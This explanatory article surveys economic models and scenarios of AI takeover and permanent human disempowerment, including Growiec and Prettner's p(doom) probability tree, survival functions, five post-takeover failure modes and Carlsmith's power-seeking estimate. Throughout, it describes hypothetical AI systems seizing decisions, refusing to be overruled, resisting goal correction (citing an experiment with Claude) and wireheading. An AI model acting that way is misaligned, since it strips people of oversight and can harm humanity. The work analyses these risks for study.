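# AI domination of humanity in economic models and takeover scenarios

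## What AI domination means and which kinds of model describe it

AI domination is a possible future state in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems make a society's important decisions and people can neither overrule them nor take back the power to decide. The transition to that state is called an AI takeover. AI systems might seize control, or people might hand it over gradually because machines decide faster or more cheaply and competitors have already done so. No society lives this way today, and researchers disagree widely about whether any ever will. Some economic models of advanced AI now include AI domination as an outcome, and their results on growth and human survival depend heavily on it. Most economic forecasts of AI assume that human control continues, meaning that people keep the practical ability to set goals for AI systems, overrule them and withdraw their authority.

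### Two tests

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a takeover as the point from which AI makes the most relevant decisions on its own and people can no longer interfere. AI domination therefore requires both that AI systems make the consequential decisions and that people cannot take back control of them.

AI domination means that people can no longer take back from AI systems the decisions that shape a whole society. Suppose a country lets an AI system set its interest rates. The country has only delegated a task if the legislature can restore the old committee next month and the committee could still do the job. But if the legislature votes to restore the committee and the AI system, which also runs the payment network, keeps setting rates anyway, the country has lost control of the decision.

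Control comes in degrees, so the boundary of AI domination is blurred. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. A city may lose control of its traffic lights but still control its budget. Their definition also requires that people can keep resetting their goals, so a population has lost control if its AI rulers supply everything it once asked for but accept no new requests. "Loss of control" in this sense is broader than AI domination, because AI systems could disrupt a food supply so badly that people lose control of it without any AI system gaining control.

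Official definitions disagree about whether a loss of control has to be irreversible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared several and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply an irreversible loss. Other definitions require that people have no clear way back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is among the stricter ones, and it covers cases in which people passively cede control as well as cases in which AI systems undermine it. For AI domination, it is enough that people cannot take the decisions back as things stand. Growiec and Prettner expect that their descendants will not be able to either, because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human cognitive powers, but this prediction about takeovers is not part of the definition.

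### Extinction, rule by owners, and delegation

People under AI domination could be numerous, healthy and rich, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats human extinction and permanent human disempowerment as separate endpoints. Its third endpoint is the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Extinction can also happen without domination, for example if a terrorist group used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone.

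Extinction and disempowerment are still linked. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes that people who care about humanity's survival currently make many of the decisions on which it depends, and that handing those decisions to AI systems indifferent to human flourishing would remove a safeguard. This link has encouraged inconsistent use of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. Individual estimates typically refer to extinction, while Growiec and Prettner use the term for either extinction or permanent disempowerment. An estimate for extinction alone doesn't measure how likely people are to survive without power.

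Rule by a few people who own AI differs from AI domination. Bales sets aside cases where a human group uses AI to seize power, since humans would still be steering. The so-called dominance doctrine also concerns human power, in this case that of the first country or company to build advanced AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) shows the distinction within one economic model. For most of the paper, human-owned companies administer the earnings of AI services, so the question is how unequally people share them. The paper then drops that assumption and lets AI make decisions independently of human preferences. In the resulting human-AI dual economy, people and autonomous AI systems each accumulate capital, and inequality among people is no longer the main worry.

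Rule by human owners and AI domination might feel much alike to somebody with no shares and no vote. Chin and colleagues note more generally that one group can have control while another has lost it. But human owners can quarrel, die or lose a revolution, and other people can then take their power. Under AI domination, no human can gain power this way, including the former owners.

Ordinary delegation is the easiest case to distinguish from AI domination in principle, but the hardest to monitor in practice. People routinely hand decisions to specialists and machines while keeping ways to change the rules or replace the decision-maker. Sienicki and Sienicki write that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every component, but they must be able to challenge decisions and revise the arrangement through institutions that work.

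### Formal authority and effective influence

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring that influence. This can happen even if a constitution still gives humans every power, because those powers may no longer have any effect. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary interruption of control meets the definition.

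They sketch one route to this outcome, in which people and institutions transfer decisions to automated systems that seem more capable or reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together they weaken the bodies through which people contest decisions and change objectives. If the means of repair also disappear, people keep formal authority but lose effective influence. A parliament in that position still meets and passes laws, but every option before it comes from systems its members cannot check, and nobody remains who could run the ministries without them. This kind of gradual disempowerment does not require a machine to rebel. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an economic counterpart, the "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity explodes while human control erodes, so output statistics would give no warning of the loss.

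The definition is rightly demanding because it requires showing that people's loss of influence is permanent. An observer could show that people have little influence at some date by examining current institutions, but showing that they can never regain it requires ruling out every plausible way they could. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but they give no calibrated scale or threshold, so nobody can yet use it to measure how close a society is to AI domination.

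Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human intelligence) would dominate people even if it treated them well. The argument uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does so. Sparrow holds that power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing the government. A superintelligence could by assumption thwart any such attempt, so its power would fail this test even if it interfered only in people's interests. Sparrow admits that an AI designed to be incapable of ever wanting to harm people strains the theory, but doubts that anyone could impose such limits, and adds that fixed motives would also make permanent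 any mistake in the AI's idea of what is good for people.

Bales uses "domination" more narrowly, for illegitimate power over people. He distinguishes it from incapacitation, where AI systems undermine people's capacity to build a flourishing life, and from disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Disenfranchisement is closest to AI domination as the economic models describe it. Bales also notes that some readers will deny that unexercised power disempowers anybody. This dispute over how bad it is to live under such power recurs throughout the subject. For example, the best outcome in Growiec and Prettner's model, "cornucopia", follows a takeover by an AI that shares human goals, but Sparrow would call the people living in it unfree.

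### Tegmark's map of outcomes

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a line or two. Five of these futures show how the two tests classify cases.

| Outcome | What happens | Who makes the decisions that matter? | Can people take them back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | AI | No |
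| Protector god | A hidden AI promotes human happiness and preserves people's feeling of control | AI, whenever it chooses to intervene | No; many people doubt that it exists |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some people alive, who feel like zoo animals | AI | No |
| Conquerors | AI takes control and then gets rid of people | AI | No, and soon nobody is left to try |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligent AI and exploit what it produces | People | Yes, as long as the confinement holds |

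In the protector god scenario, people believe that they govern themselves, which makes it the purest case of authority without influence. In the conquerors scenario, domination is only a stage on the way to extinction. The enslaved god scenario leaves people in charge but does not specify which people. According to Conn's summary, the wealth this AI creates may serve good or bad ends depending on its human controllers.

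Other entries are harder to classify. A "gatekeeper" AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as possible, so people lose that one major decision but keep most others. In "descendants", AI systems replace humanity with its blessing, which is more like succession than rule. In "1984", only humans do the oppressing, through a surveillance state that bans certain kinds of AI research.

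Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, urged readers to ask which future they want instead of waiting to see what happens, and reported answers from the first 14,866 people to respond. He did not offer the catalogue of twelve futures as predictions, and it includes no probabilities or mechanism that would lead from the present to any of them.

### Terms that the models share

Transformative AI is AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, so firms could automate all human labour. Growiec and Prettner consider this a somewhat higher bar than artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches or surpasses human thinking across a wide range of tasks. The bar is higher because transformative AI must also be widely usable in the economy. The definition doesn't specify who controls the AI.

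Alignment is agreement between an AI system's goals and the long-run good of people. The word is also used more narrowly for training today's chatbots to produce fewer unwanted answers, but success at that does not establish alignment in the broader sense. Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to have its goals corrected when they prove wrong or circumstances change. For example, an AI might begin with excellent goals and run industries whose emissions turn out, decades later, to be deadly. If it is not corrigible, it will resist having its goals changed in response, and the harm will continue.

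Neither property means that humans control the AI. In Growiec and Prettner's account, the corrigible AI revises its own objectives, and people still have no way to compel it.

Complements are inputs that need each other, as a lorry needs a driver; substitutes can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures which of the two a pair of inputs is, and 1 is the dividing line. A standard production formula makes the difference visible:

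Y = (½M^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is output, M is machine work and H is human work. If human work stays at 1 while machine work rises from 1 to 10,000, the effect on output depends on the elasticity, σ. When σ is 0.5, the inputs are complements, and output rises from 1 to just under 2, a limit it can never pass. When σ is 2, they are substitutes, and output rises from 1 to about 2,550. In the first case human work is a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits output however much the other input grows. Much of the disagreement among economists about AI is over whether they expect σ to be above or below 1, and for which tasks. When the task is decision-making, σ also bears on who governs.

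### Four kinds of analysis

An economist builds a growth model from equations that relate output to capital, labour and software, together with assumptions about saving and technical progress. The model yields paths for output and consumption, and often for wages and the division of income. The economist generally assumes who is in charge rather than deriving it from the model. Some models also rank the futures they generate, which requires a value for risk aversion, θ, a measure of how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. If θ is above 1, total satisfaction has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth adds only a limited benefit to weigh against a risk of catastrophe.

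A probability tree is used to calculate the chance of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the events leading to it, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of leading to a takeover once it arrives, the chance of a takeover is 25%. The accuracy of the result depends on the probabilities at the branches. *The Economics of p(doom)* contains both a tree and a growth model. Growiec and Prettner present their branch probabilities as illustrations because they know of no expert estimates for the separate steps.

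A written scenario is a sequence of events worked out from assumptions about what AI systems can do and how companies and governments behave. It is detailed enough for readers to identify any step they doubt. A scenario is not a forecast, and its detail can mislead. A story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, has about an 11 per cent chance of happening as told. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway.

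Policy foresight exercises use existing scenarios to work out what officials should prepare for. Stix and colleagues charted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence. They used economic impact as a proxy for both and gave each axis an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100. They sorted the scenarios into three grades, from "deviation", which is easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control to "strict" loss of control, which they equate with outcomes such as extinction. They recommended limits on where organisations deploy AI systems and on what they permit those systems to do. They gave no probabilities. They also excluded human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, so their chart omits futures in which people live comfortably under AI rule.

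## Takeover as a branch in a probability tree

In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner split the danger from AI into four uncertain events. Transformative AI arrives within a chosen period with probability p1. If it arrives, it takes over the decisions that matter with probability p2. An AI that has taken over is misaligned with probability p3. If it is aligned, there is a probability p4 that it is not corrigible and so keeps pursuing its original goals after they have become harmful. Each probability after p1 is conditional on the earlier events on the same path.

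### From arrival to doom

The tree has five end points. If transformative AI does not arrive, the economy gets a small to moderate lift from narrower AI and otherwise carries on as before. If it arrives but never takes over, growth is faster but does not explode, because Growiec and Prettner expect slow human decisions to hold it back. A takeover by a misaligned AI ends in doom. So does a takeover by an aligned AI that is not corrigible, though later. Only a takeover by an AI that is both aligned and corrigible leads to cornucopia. The probability of doom is the sum of the two bad paths:

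p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the misaligned path contributes 0.125 and the non-corrigible path 0.0625, so p(doom) is about 19%. Growiec's (2026) lecture slides, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, also give the probability of cornucopia as p1·p2·(1 − p3)·(1 − p4), which is about 6% with the same values.

Growiec and Prettner give reasons to expect p3 and p4 to be high. People do not know their own values exactly, so whoever writes the AI's goals has to use a proxy such as GDP, and a powerful optimiser will exploit any gap between the proxy and what people want. Training may also produce goals that differ from the ones the developers intended. Developers get only one critical attempt, because an AI in control will not let anyone reprogram it. As for p4, an AI that maximises its present goals has a reason to resist new ones, because adopting them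 would make the present goals harder to achieve. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers saw this kind of resistance in Anthropic's language model Claude. If AI systems resist correction by default, as Growiec and Prettner argue, p4 could be as low as 0.1 only if developers had solved the hard problem of making these systems accept correction.

### Domination is the larger number

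The chance of AI domination in this tree is p1·p2. This includes both doom and takeovers after which AI treats people well, because AI is in charge in either case.

| Outcome | All four at 0.5 | p1 = 1, p2 = 0.8, p3 = p4 = 0.1 | p1 = p2 = 0.4, p3 = 0.9, p4 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Transformative AI, people in charge | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| AI domination | 25% | 80% | 16% |
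| Domination that ends in doom | 18.75% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Domination that ends in cornucopia | 6.25% | 64.8% | 0.8% |

The values with p2 at 0.8 come from a table in which Growiec and Prettner list branch probabilities beside the p(doom) figures of well-known people and groups. They put domination at 80% and doom at about 15%. On these values, people will probably lose control to a machine that looks after them, though someone who heard only the 15% might suppose they will probably keep it. The right-hand column is an invented comparison in which doom is still 15% but domination is only 16%. So a p(doom) figure on its own gives almost no information about how likely domination is.

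The branch values are Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, not the views of the people named in the table. Growiec and Prettner use p3 = p4 = 0.1 for both the businessman Elon Musk and a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, so a takeover has a 19% chance of ending in doom in either case. The superforecasters' p(doom) is far lower than Musk's, and the illustrations attribute the whole difference to whether transformative AI arrives and takes over. Musk and the superforecasters might instead disagree about alignment, but one could not tell from their overall figures.

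Those overall figures are shaky too. They come from the *List of p(doom) values* maintained by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI warns that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon. It also reports that p(doom) most often refers to the likelihood of AI taking over from humanity. An estimate in that sense should be compared with p1·p2, not with the formula for doom. With p2 at 0.8 and p3 and p4 both at 0.1, switching the definition from doom to takeover raises the answer from 15% to 80%.

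Domination and doom also respond to different policies. If all four probabilities start at 0.5 and better alignment research halves p3, doom falls from 18.75% to about 15.6%, but domination stays at 25% because it depends only on p1 and p2. In this tree, alignment research makes rule by AI safer but no less likely. It might even raise p2, if people hand over decisions more readily to machines they trust.

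### Survival after a takeover

The tree gives the chance that a takeover ends badly but not the date. For the timing, Growiec and Prettner use a survival function, M(t), which is the probability that humanity still exists t years after the takeover. They derive it from a hazard rate, m(t), the risk of extinction at each moment for a humanity that has survived so far:

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

If the hazard is a constant 1% a year, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving 50 years and a 37% chance of surviving 100. Its expected lifespan is the area under the M(t) curve, in this case 100 years. Any constant hazard above zero, however small, makes eventual extinction certain. If M(t) declines as slowly as 1/t, eventual extinction is still certain, but the expected lifespan is infinite because the small chance of surviving for an enormously long time adds so much to the average.

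M(t) then enters the sum that a planner acting for humanity would try to make as large as possible:

maximise ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) M(t) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C − δK

C is human consumption, u(C) is the satisfaction it gives, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. Y is output, K is capital, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. The constraint means that output people consume cannot also go into new machines.

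A constant hazard has the same effect on this sum as extra impatience, so an extinction risk of 1% a year is equivalent to adding one percentage point to ρ. Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to invest in preventing it.

### Five ways a takeover goes wrong

In the cornucopia scenario, the AI solves the planner's problem with M(t) equal to 1 forever. Growiec and Prettner then describe five failures, any of which may occur because the AI's goals were wrong from the start, or because good goals later became bad and the AI would not correct them.

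**An indifferent AI.** The AI cares about some good that people neither want nor can live on, which Growiec and Prettner write as C†. In the standard cartoon example, it is paperclips. The AI's problem is:

maximise ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C†(t)) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C† − δK

Human consumption is missing from both the objective and the constraint. The AI grows no food because doing so would use energy and materials that could make more C†, not because it is hostile to humans. Everyone dies at once, and M(t) is 0 from the moment of takeover.

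**A goal defined too narrowly.** People need two kinds of consumption, C1 and C2, but the AI's goal covers only C1:

maximise ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C1(t)) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C1 − C2 − δK

C2 might be fresh water, a nutrient or breathable air. It appears among the costs but not in the objective, so the AI cuts it to the lowest level it can, typically zero. If the AI can already supply C1 without C2, people die immediately. If the two come bundled, people live until the AI discovers how to separate them, and M(t) is 1 until that date and 0 afterwards.

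Suppose the AI's goal includes food but not clean air. As long as crops grow outdoors, the AI keeps the air fit for crops, and people can breathe it. Once the AI can grow crops more cheaply in sealed buildings, it has no reason to keep the outside air clean. Until then, nobody could tell this AI from a well-aligned one by looking at consumption or survival.

**The AI's goal is defined too widely.** It covers everything people need but also counts something lethal as a benefit. Growiec and Prettner give the examples of bacteria that help make energy from biomass but kill people, and an addictive drug that nobody had encountered when the AI's values became fixed. People die when the AI starts producing something like this, which could happen immediately or many years later.

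**Mounting side effects.** The AI pursues a reasonable goal, but growth gradually makes the world more dangerous, so the hazard rises smoothly instead of jumping on a single date. Growiec and Prettner take the idea from growth models in which people are still in charge, and the hazard rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. People in those models spend more on safety once they notice the danger, so the risk can eventually decline. Growiec and Prettner expect a corrigible AI to do the same, but an AI whose values became fixed before anyone knew about the danger may never respond to it.

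In one version of this case, the hazard is ε times the logarithm of consumption, where ε measures how dangerous consumption is. If consumption starts at subsistence level and grows at a rate g, humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is √(π/(2εg)). With ε at 0.001, that is 72 years if consumption grows 30% a year and 177 years if it grows 5% a year. Faster growth shortens the expected lifespan because consumption reaches dangerous levels sooner.

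The side effects could include nuclear war or a buildup of toxic pollutants. They could also be psychological, as people lose agency and purpose in an automated world, so this failure can end in permanent incapacity as well as extinction.

**An AI that stops working.** The AI that runs a fully automated world might shut down, or alter itself to register unlimited reward without doing anything, a failure known as wireheading. People would be left with machines they could neither understand nor repair, and would have to rebuild what they could with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive level and amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner leave open whether people would survive. Their scheme classifies the outcome as no takeover if the AI wireheads at the very moment of takeover, before it has done any harm.

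### Whose welfare a benevolent AI would serve

Even an AI that wants people to flourish needs a rule for combining the welfare of different people. Growiec and Prettner consider three. Under the total rule, which they name after Jeremy Bentham, the AI maximises the sum of everyone's satisfaction, so it has reason to add people as well as to make existing people better off. Under the average rule, named after John Stuart Mill, the number of people doesn't matter. Under the worst-off rule, named after John Rawls, the AI considers only the person who consumes least.

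These rules can favour very different population sizes. Suppose the AI has 100 units of consumption to distribute, each person needs 1 unit to survive, and satisfaction is the natural logarithm of a person's consumption. If the AI can also choose the size of the population, the total rule favours 37 people with about 2.7 units each, while the average rule favours one person with all 100.

Existing people can lose under the total rule, because the AI keeps adding newcomers who reduce everyone's share. With other assumptions about satisfaction, this leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. The average rule endangers people whom the AI regards as surplus. Growiec and Prettner note that the AI's preference for a small population could mean anything from birth control to killing. Their version of the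 average rule also leaves out how consumption is distributed, so the poor can lose as well.

Under the worst-off rule, the rich lose because the AI redistributes until everyone has the same amount. Growiec and Prettner hold the population constant in this comparison. If the AI could choose the population under their formula, it would again prefer a small one, because each person's equal share would be larger.

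They treat the three rules as extreme cases of one general formula, with one number for aversion to inequality and another for the weight on population size. A benevolent AI would have to choose a value for each, and its choices would differ from what some people want, and perhaps from what the average person wants. Human governments face this choice too, but voters can remove a government whose answer they dislike. The probability that an AI's goals will depart from the human good, p3, is hard to define, let alone estimate, because people disagree about what that good is.

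### Testing the tree

Growiec and Prettner assign no AI risk to the branches without a takeover. They acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, so the total risk is higher than their figures. This omission matters more when a takeover is less likely. Suppose that misuse or accidents have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever people remain in charge. With p1 at 1 and p2 at 0.8, people remain in charge only 20% of the time, so this adds 2 percentage points to the 15% chance of doom. In the invented comparison, where domination has a probability of 16%, it adds more than 8 points.

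The zero also fits badly with their account of side effects, because they took that hazard from models of economies run by people. If growth creates danger in those economies, it should also create some in a fast-growing economy with transformative AI and human managers. Growiec gives Tegmark's enslaved god, a superintelligence held captive by humans, as an example of the no-takeover branch, but human control would not rule out a catastrophe.

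The tree also has no branch for an AI that is misaligned but corrigible. Growiec and Prettner apply p4 only to AI systems that begin with good goals and assume that every misaligned one leads to doom. If a misaligned AI had the same 90% chance of being corrigible as an aligned one, the probability of doom in the example with p2 at 0.8 would fall from about 15% to 8%. Their answer is that an AI that attaches no value to people has no reason to revise its goals in their favour, and that in the indifferent case everyone dies before any revision could help. This answer is weaker for an AI with a slightly defective goal, such as one that omits a nutrient, if years pass before the defect becomes lethal.

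Growiec and Prettner also assume that takeover is permanent, because the gap in capabilities would keep widening and an AI in control would prevent people from switching it off. They expect power to concentrate in a single AI, since software can be copied at almost no cost and small differences in ability compound. They think a lasting balance of power among several AI systems would also be bad for people.

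These are reasons to think recovery unlikely, but the tree treats it as impossible, and small chances add up over a long delay. Suppose people had a 2% chance each year of regaining control from an aligned AI that cannot correct its goals, and that its goals would become deadly after 50 years. The chance that the AI was still in control by then would be only 36%, so nearly two-thirds of that path's contribution to doom would disappear. The misaligned path would change little if death came at once. Their fifth failure is also a partial exception to permanence, because an AI that stops working no longer rules anybody, even though people did not overthrow it.

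Finally, the tree counts both extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom, although most of the five failures end in death. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives rough guesses for a takeover by misaligned AI, with about a 25% chance of human extinction and an expected death toll of about half the people then alive. If those guesses are right, about three in four misaligned takeovers would leave survivors without power.

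Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agrees that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping them alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a very weak preference for human survival might be enough. Redwood puts the chance that an AI has at least such a weak motive at about 85%, but allows that this motive would not be enough in some cases, such as when several AI systems are racing one another. It adds separate risks that the AI kills people to win or keep power, or because it actively wants to.

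These guesses are speculative, as the notes stress, and depend heavily on that 85%. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little was no more than 10–15%. Still, the argument shows that the indifferent case requires the weight on human survival in Growiec and Prettner's formula to be exactly zero. A weight slightly above zero could change the result from extinction to disempowerment.

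Their survival function, M(t), cannot reflect that change because it measures whether humanity exists. People who live comfortably under an AI they cannot overrule count the same as people who govern themselves. The tree includes disempowerment in doom, but the welfare formula has no separate penalty for it. Cornucopia can therefore rank as the best outcome even though people there have permanently lost control.

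### An earlier decomposition

Before economists did so, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, all about events by 2070. The estimate appears in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

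| Premise, given the ones before it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
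| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Unlike Growiec and Prettner, Carlsmith separates disempowerment from catastrophe. He puts the chance of disempowerment at 5.4%. His last premise is that this disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and a reader who thinks AI systems might run the future well can lower its probability without changing the others. Carlsmith gives the premise 95%, by his own account after little thought. He limits it to disempowerment that AI systems impose on people, and allows that sharing power with them might eventually be right if people chose it knowingly.

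Misalignment also plays a different role in the two calculations. For Carlsmith it causes the takeover, because AI systems with faulty goals seize power that nobody meant to give them. Growiec and Prettner think competition could lead people to hand over power to any sufficiently capable AI, so the AI's goals enter their tree only after the takeover branch. Their tree therefore includes takeover by a benevolent AI, which Carlsmith's premises exclude. His 5.4% is the estimated probability of involuntary disempowerment by misaligned AI, which is a narrower event than AI domination.

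Carlsmith gives people more chances to recover. He estimates a 60% chance that the world contains power-seeking AI even after it has done a trillion dollars of damage. He also considers a standoff in which people cannot remove a misaligned AI but share power with it, though he doubts this would last. The later tree includes neither partial nor failed takeovers.

The way the problem is divided up can skew both calculations. Carlsmith warned that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat linked events as more independent than they are. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each additional premise lowers the result. He restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six. With low and high values for the premises, his result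 ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false, he regarded the product of their probabilities as a lower bound for that kind of risk. His estimate excludes misuse by people, as does Growiec and Prettner's.

Other people who tried the exercise reached different conclusions. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah reported an estimate of 3% before looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and about 4% after deciding that the figure for damaging power-seeking had been too low. Nate Soares, another researcher, disagreed with the report on several points, including when advanced AI would arrive, which Soares expected to happen much sooner.

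Carlsmith himself raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022, without publishing new probabilities for the premises. If the first two premises are taken as certain, his original probabilities for the other four multiply to 9.9%.

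## Why some growth models remove people from decisions

The probability tree includes a branch for takeover but no explanation of why one would happen. Growiec and Prettner offer one from growth theory. They argue that an economy can grow explosively only if production has no slow human steps left, and that decisions by managers, politicians and generals are such steps.

### Hardware and software

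The theory begins with a point about physics. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, reason that producing anything takes a physical action, which uses energy, and a set of instructions, which is information. Economists usually divide the inputs to production into capital and labour. Growiec and his co-authors divide them into hardware, X, which performs the action, and software, S, which directs it:

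Y = F(X, S)

Hardware includes human muscle as well as machines, computers and robots. Software includes human thinking as well as computer code, and AI is part of the code. In a bakery, the baker's arms and the mixing machine are hardware, while the baker's know-how and the program that runs the oven are software. Hardware and software are complements, because baking requires both an oven and instructions. Within each category, people and machines can replace each other, at least in a single narrow task.

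This division separates mechanisation, in which machines replace muscle, from automation, in which code replaces thought. The Industrial Revolution was mostly mechanisation, and it increased the demand for people who could think. Growiec and colleagues warn that this history is no guarantee that people will have work once code can do the thinking too.

Human and digital software also grow in different ways:

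H = AhN and Ψ = AψχK

H is human thinking, which depends on technological knowledge (A), average skill (h) and the number of people (N). Ψ is digital software, which depends on the same knowledge, the skill of the algorithms (ψ) and the stock of computing power (χK, the part of capital K that consists of computers). Each person has only one brain, but firms can build more computers per person and copy software onto them at almost no cost.

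### Two limits on output

How much AI can add to S depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and human thinking. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* applies the standard production formula to S, with ω in place of ρ. With equal weights on the human input, H, and the AI input, AI, it is:

S = (½H^ω + ½AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Suppose the human input is 1 and the AI input is 1,000.

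| Inputs | S with an elasticity of 0.5 (ω = −1) | S with perfect substitutes (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human 1, AI 1,000 | 1.998 | 500.5 |
| Human 1, AI 2,000 | 1.999 | 1,000.5 |
| Human 2, AI 1,000 | 3.99 | 501 |

When the elasticity of substitution between the AI and human inputs is 0.5, doubling the AI input raises S by about 0.05%, while doubling the human input almost doubles S. When the two inputs are perfect substitutes, the AI input accounts for nearly all of S, and adding people barely changes it.

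The American economy has looked much more like the middle column. Growiec and colleagues chose values for their model that roughly reproduce US growth, labour's share of income and the pay gap between cognitive and manual work from 1968 to 2019. The resulting elasticity between human thinking and digital software was about 0.36. With these values, even unlimited digital software would raise output only about 12% above its average for the period if human work and hardware stayed the same. But the data end before today's AI models arrived, and the elasticity could change.

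People could lose their role in decisions suddenly, because most tasks have several steps. Suppose a bank's software can assess 1,000 loan applications an hour, but a loan officer who can read only ten an hour must sign each one. Faster software would not increase the number of loans. If the bank lets the software sign, it can immediately go from processing ten applications an hour to 1,000. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, Growiec (2025) expects the whole economy to make the same switch when AI can do every essential cognitive task.

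Growiec and Prettner write the two cases as limits for an economy in which machines have become very abundant relative to people:

Partial automation: Y ≈ F(αK, γAhN)

Full automation: Y ≈ αa_K K

Here α, γ and a_K are constants. Under partial automation, human thinking (AhN) limits output no matter how many machines there are, so lasting growth depends on technology that makes human thinking more productive. Under full automation, AI supplies the instructions and can run on every computer, so hardware becomes the scarce input. Output then grows at the same rate as the stock of computers and robots.

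They assume that the economy with a human bottleneck grows 1.75% a year, based on past growth. They expect the fully automated economy to grow about 20–30% a year, based on the past growth of computing power. At 1.75%, output doubles about every 40 years and is 2.4 times as large after 50 years. At 20%, it doubles every three and a half years and is about 22,000 times as large after 50 years.

The equations imply that output will follow hardware, but not that hardware will keep growing at 20–30%. That rate comes from a period when computing was a small part of the economy and could draw on the rest for electricity, buildings and staff. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy and other supporting inputs will not run short, and they also test growth rates from 5% to 40%.

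Explosive growth is also possible without the hardware-software framework. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) derives it from a simple model with no technological progress. If an AI system that can replace a worker is cheap enough, the economy can spend part of its output on more of these systems, which then produce more output. The model treats human and digital workers as the same labour input, so it does not distinguish workers who give orders from those who carry them out.

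Physical work could delay explosive growth. Growiec and Prettner leave human physical labour out of their scenarios, but *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats physical tasks as much harder to automate than cognitive ones. In its two-task example, labour still receives about half of all income after machines take over cognitive work, and its share reaches zero only by year 100. In such an economy, AI could make all the decisions while a shortage of human physical labour kept growth slow. AI domination can therefore happen without explosive growth, whether or not explosive growth requires it.

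### From explosive growth to takeover

Growiec and Prettner argue that it cannot. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Producing a society's output requires managerial, political and military decisions, which are tasks like any other.
2. As long as people make these decisions, they are bottlenecks that hold back everything else.
3. Explosive growth, at least ten times faster than in the past, requires full automation and so leaves no room for human bottlenecks.
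4. Explosive growth therefore requires AI to make these decisions, which Growiec and Prettner call a takeover.

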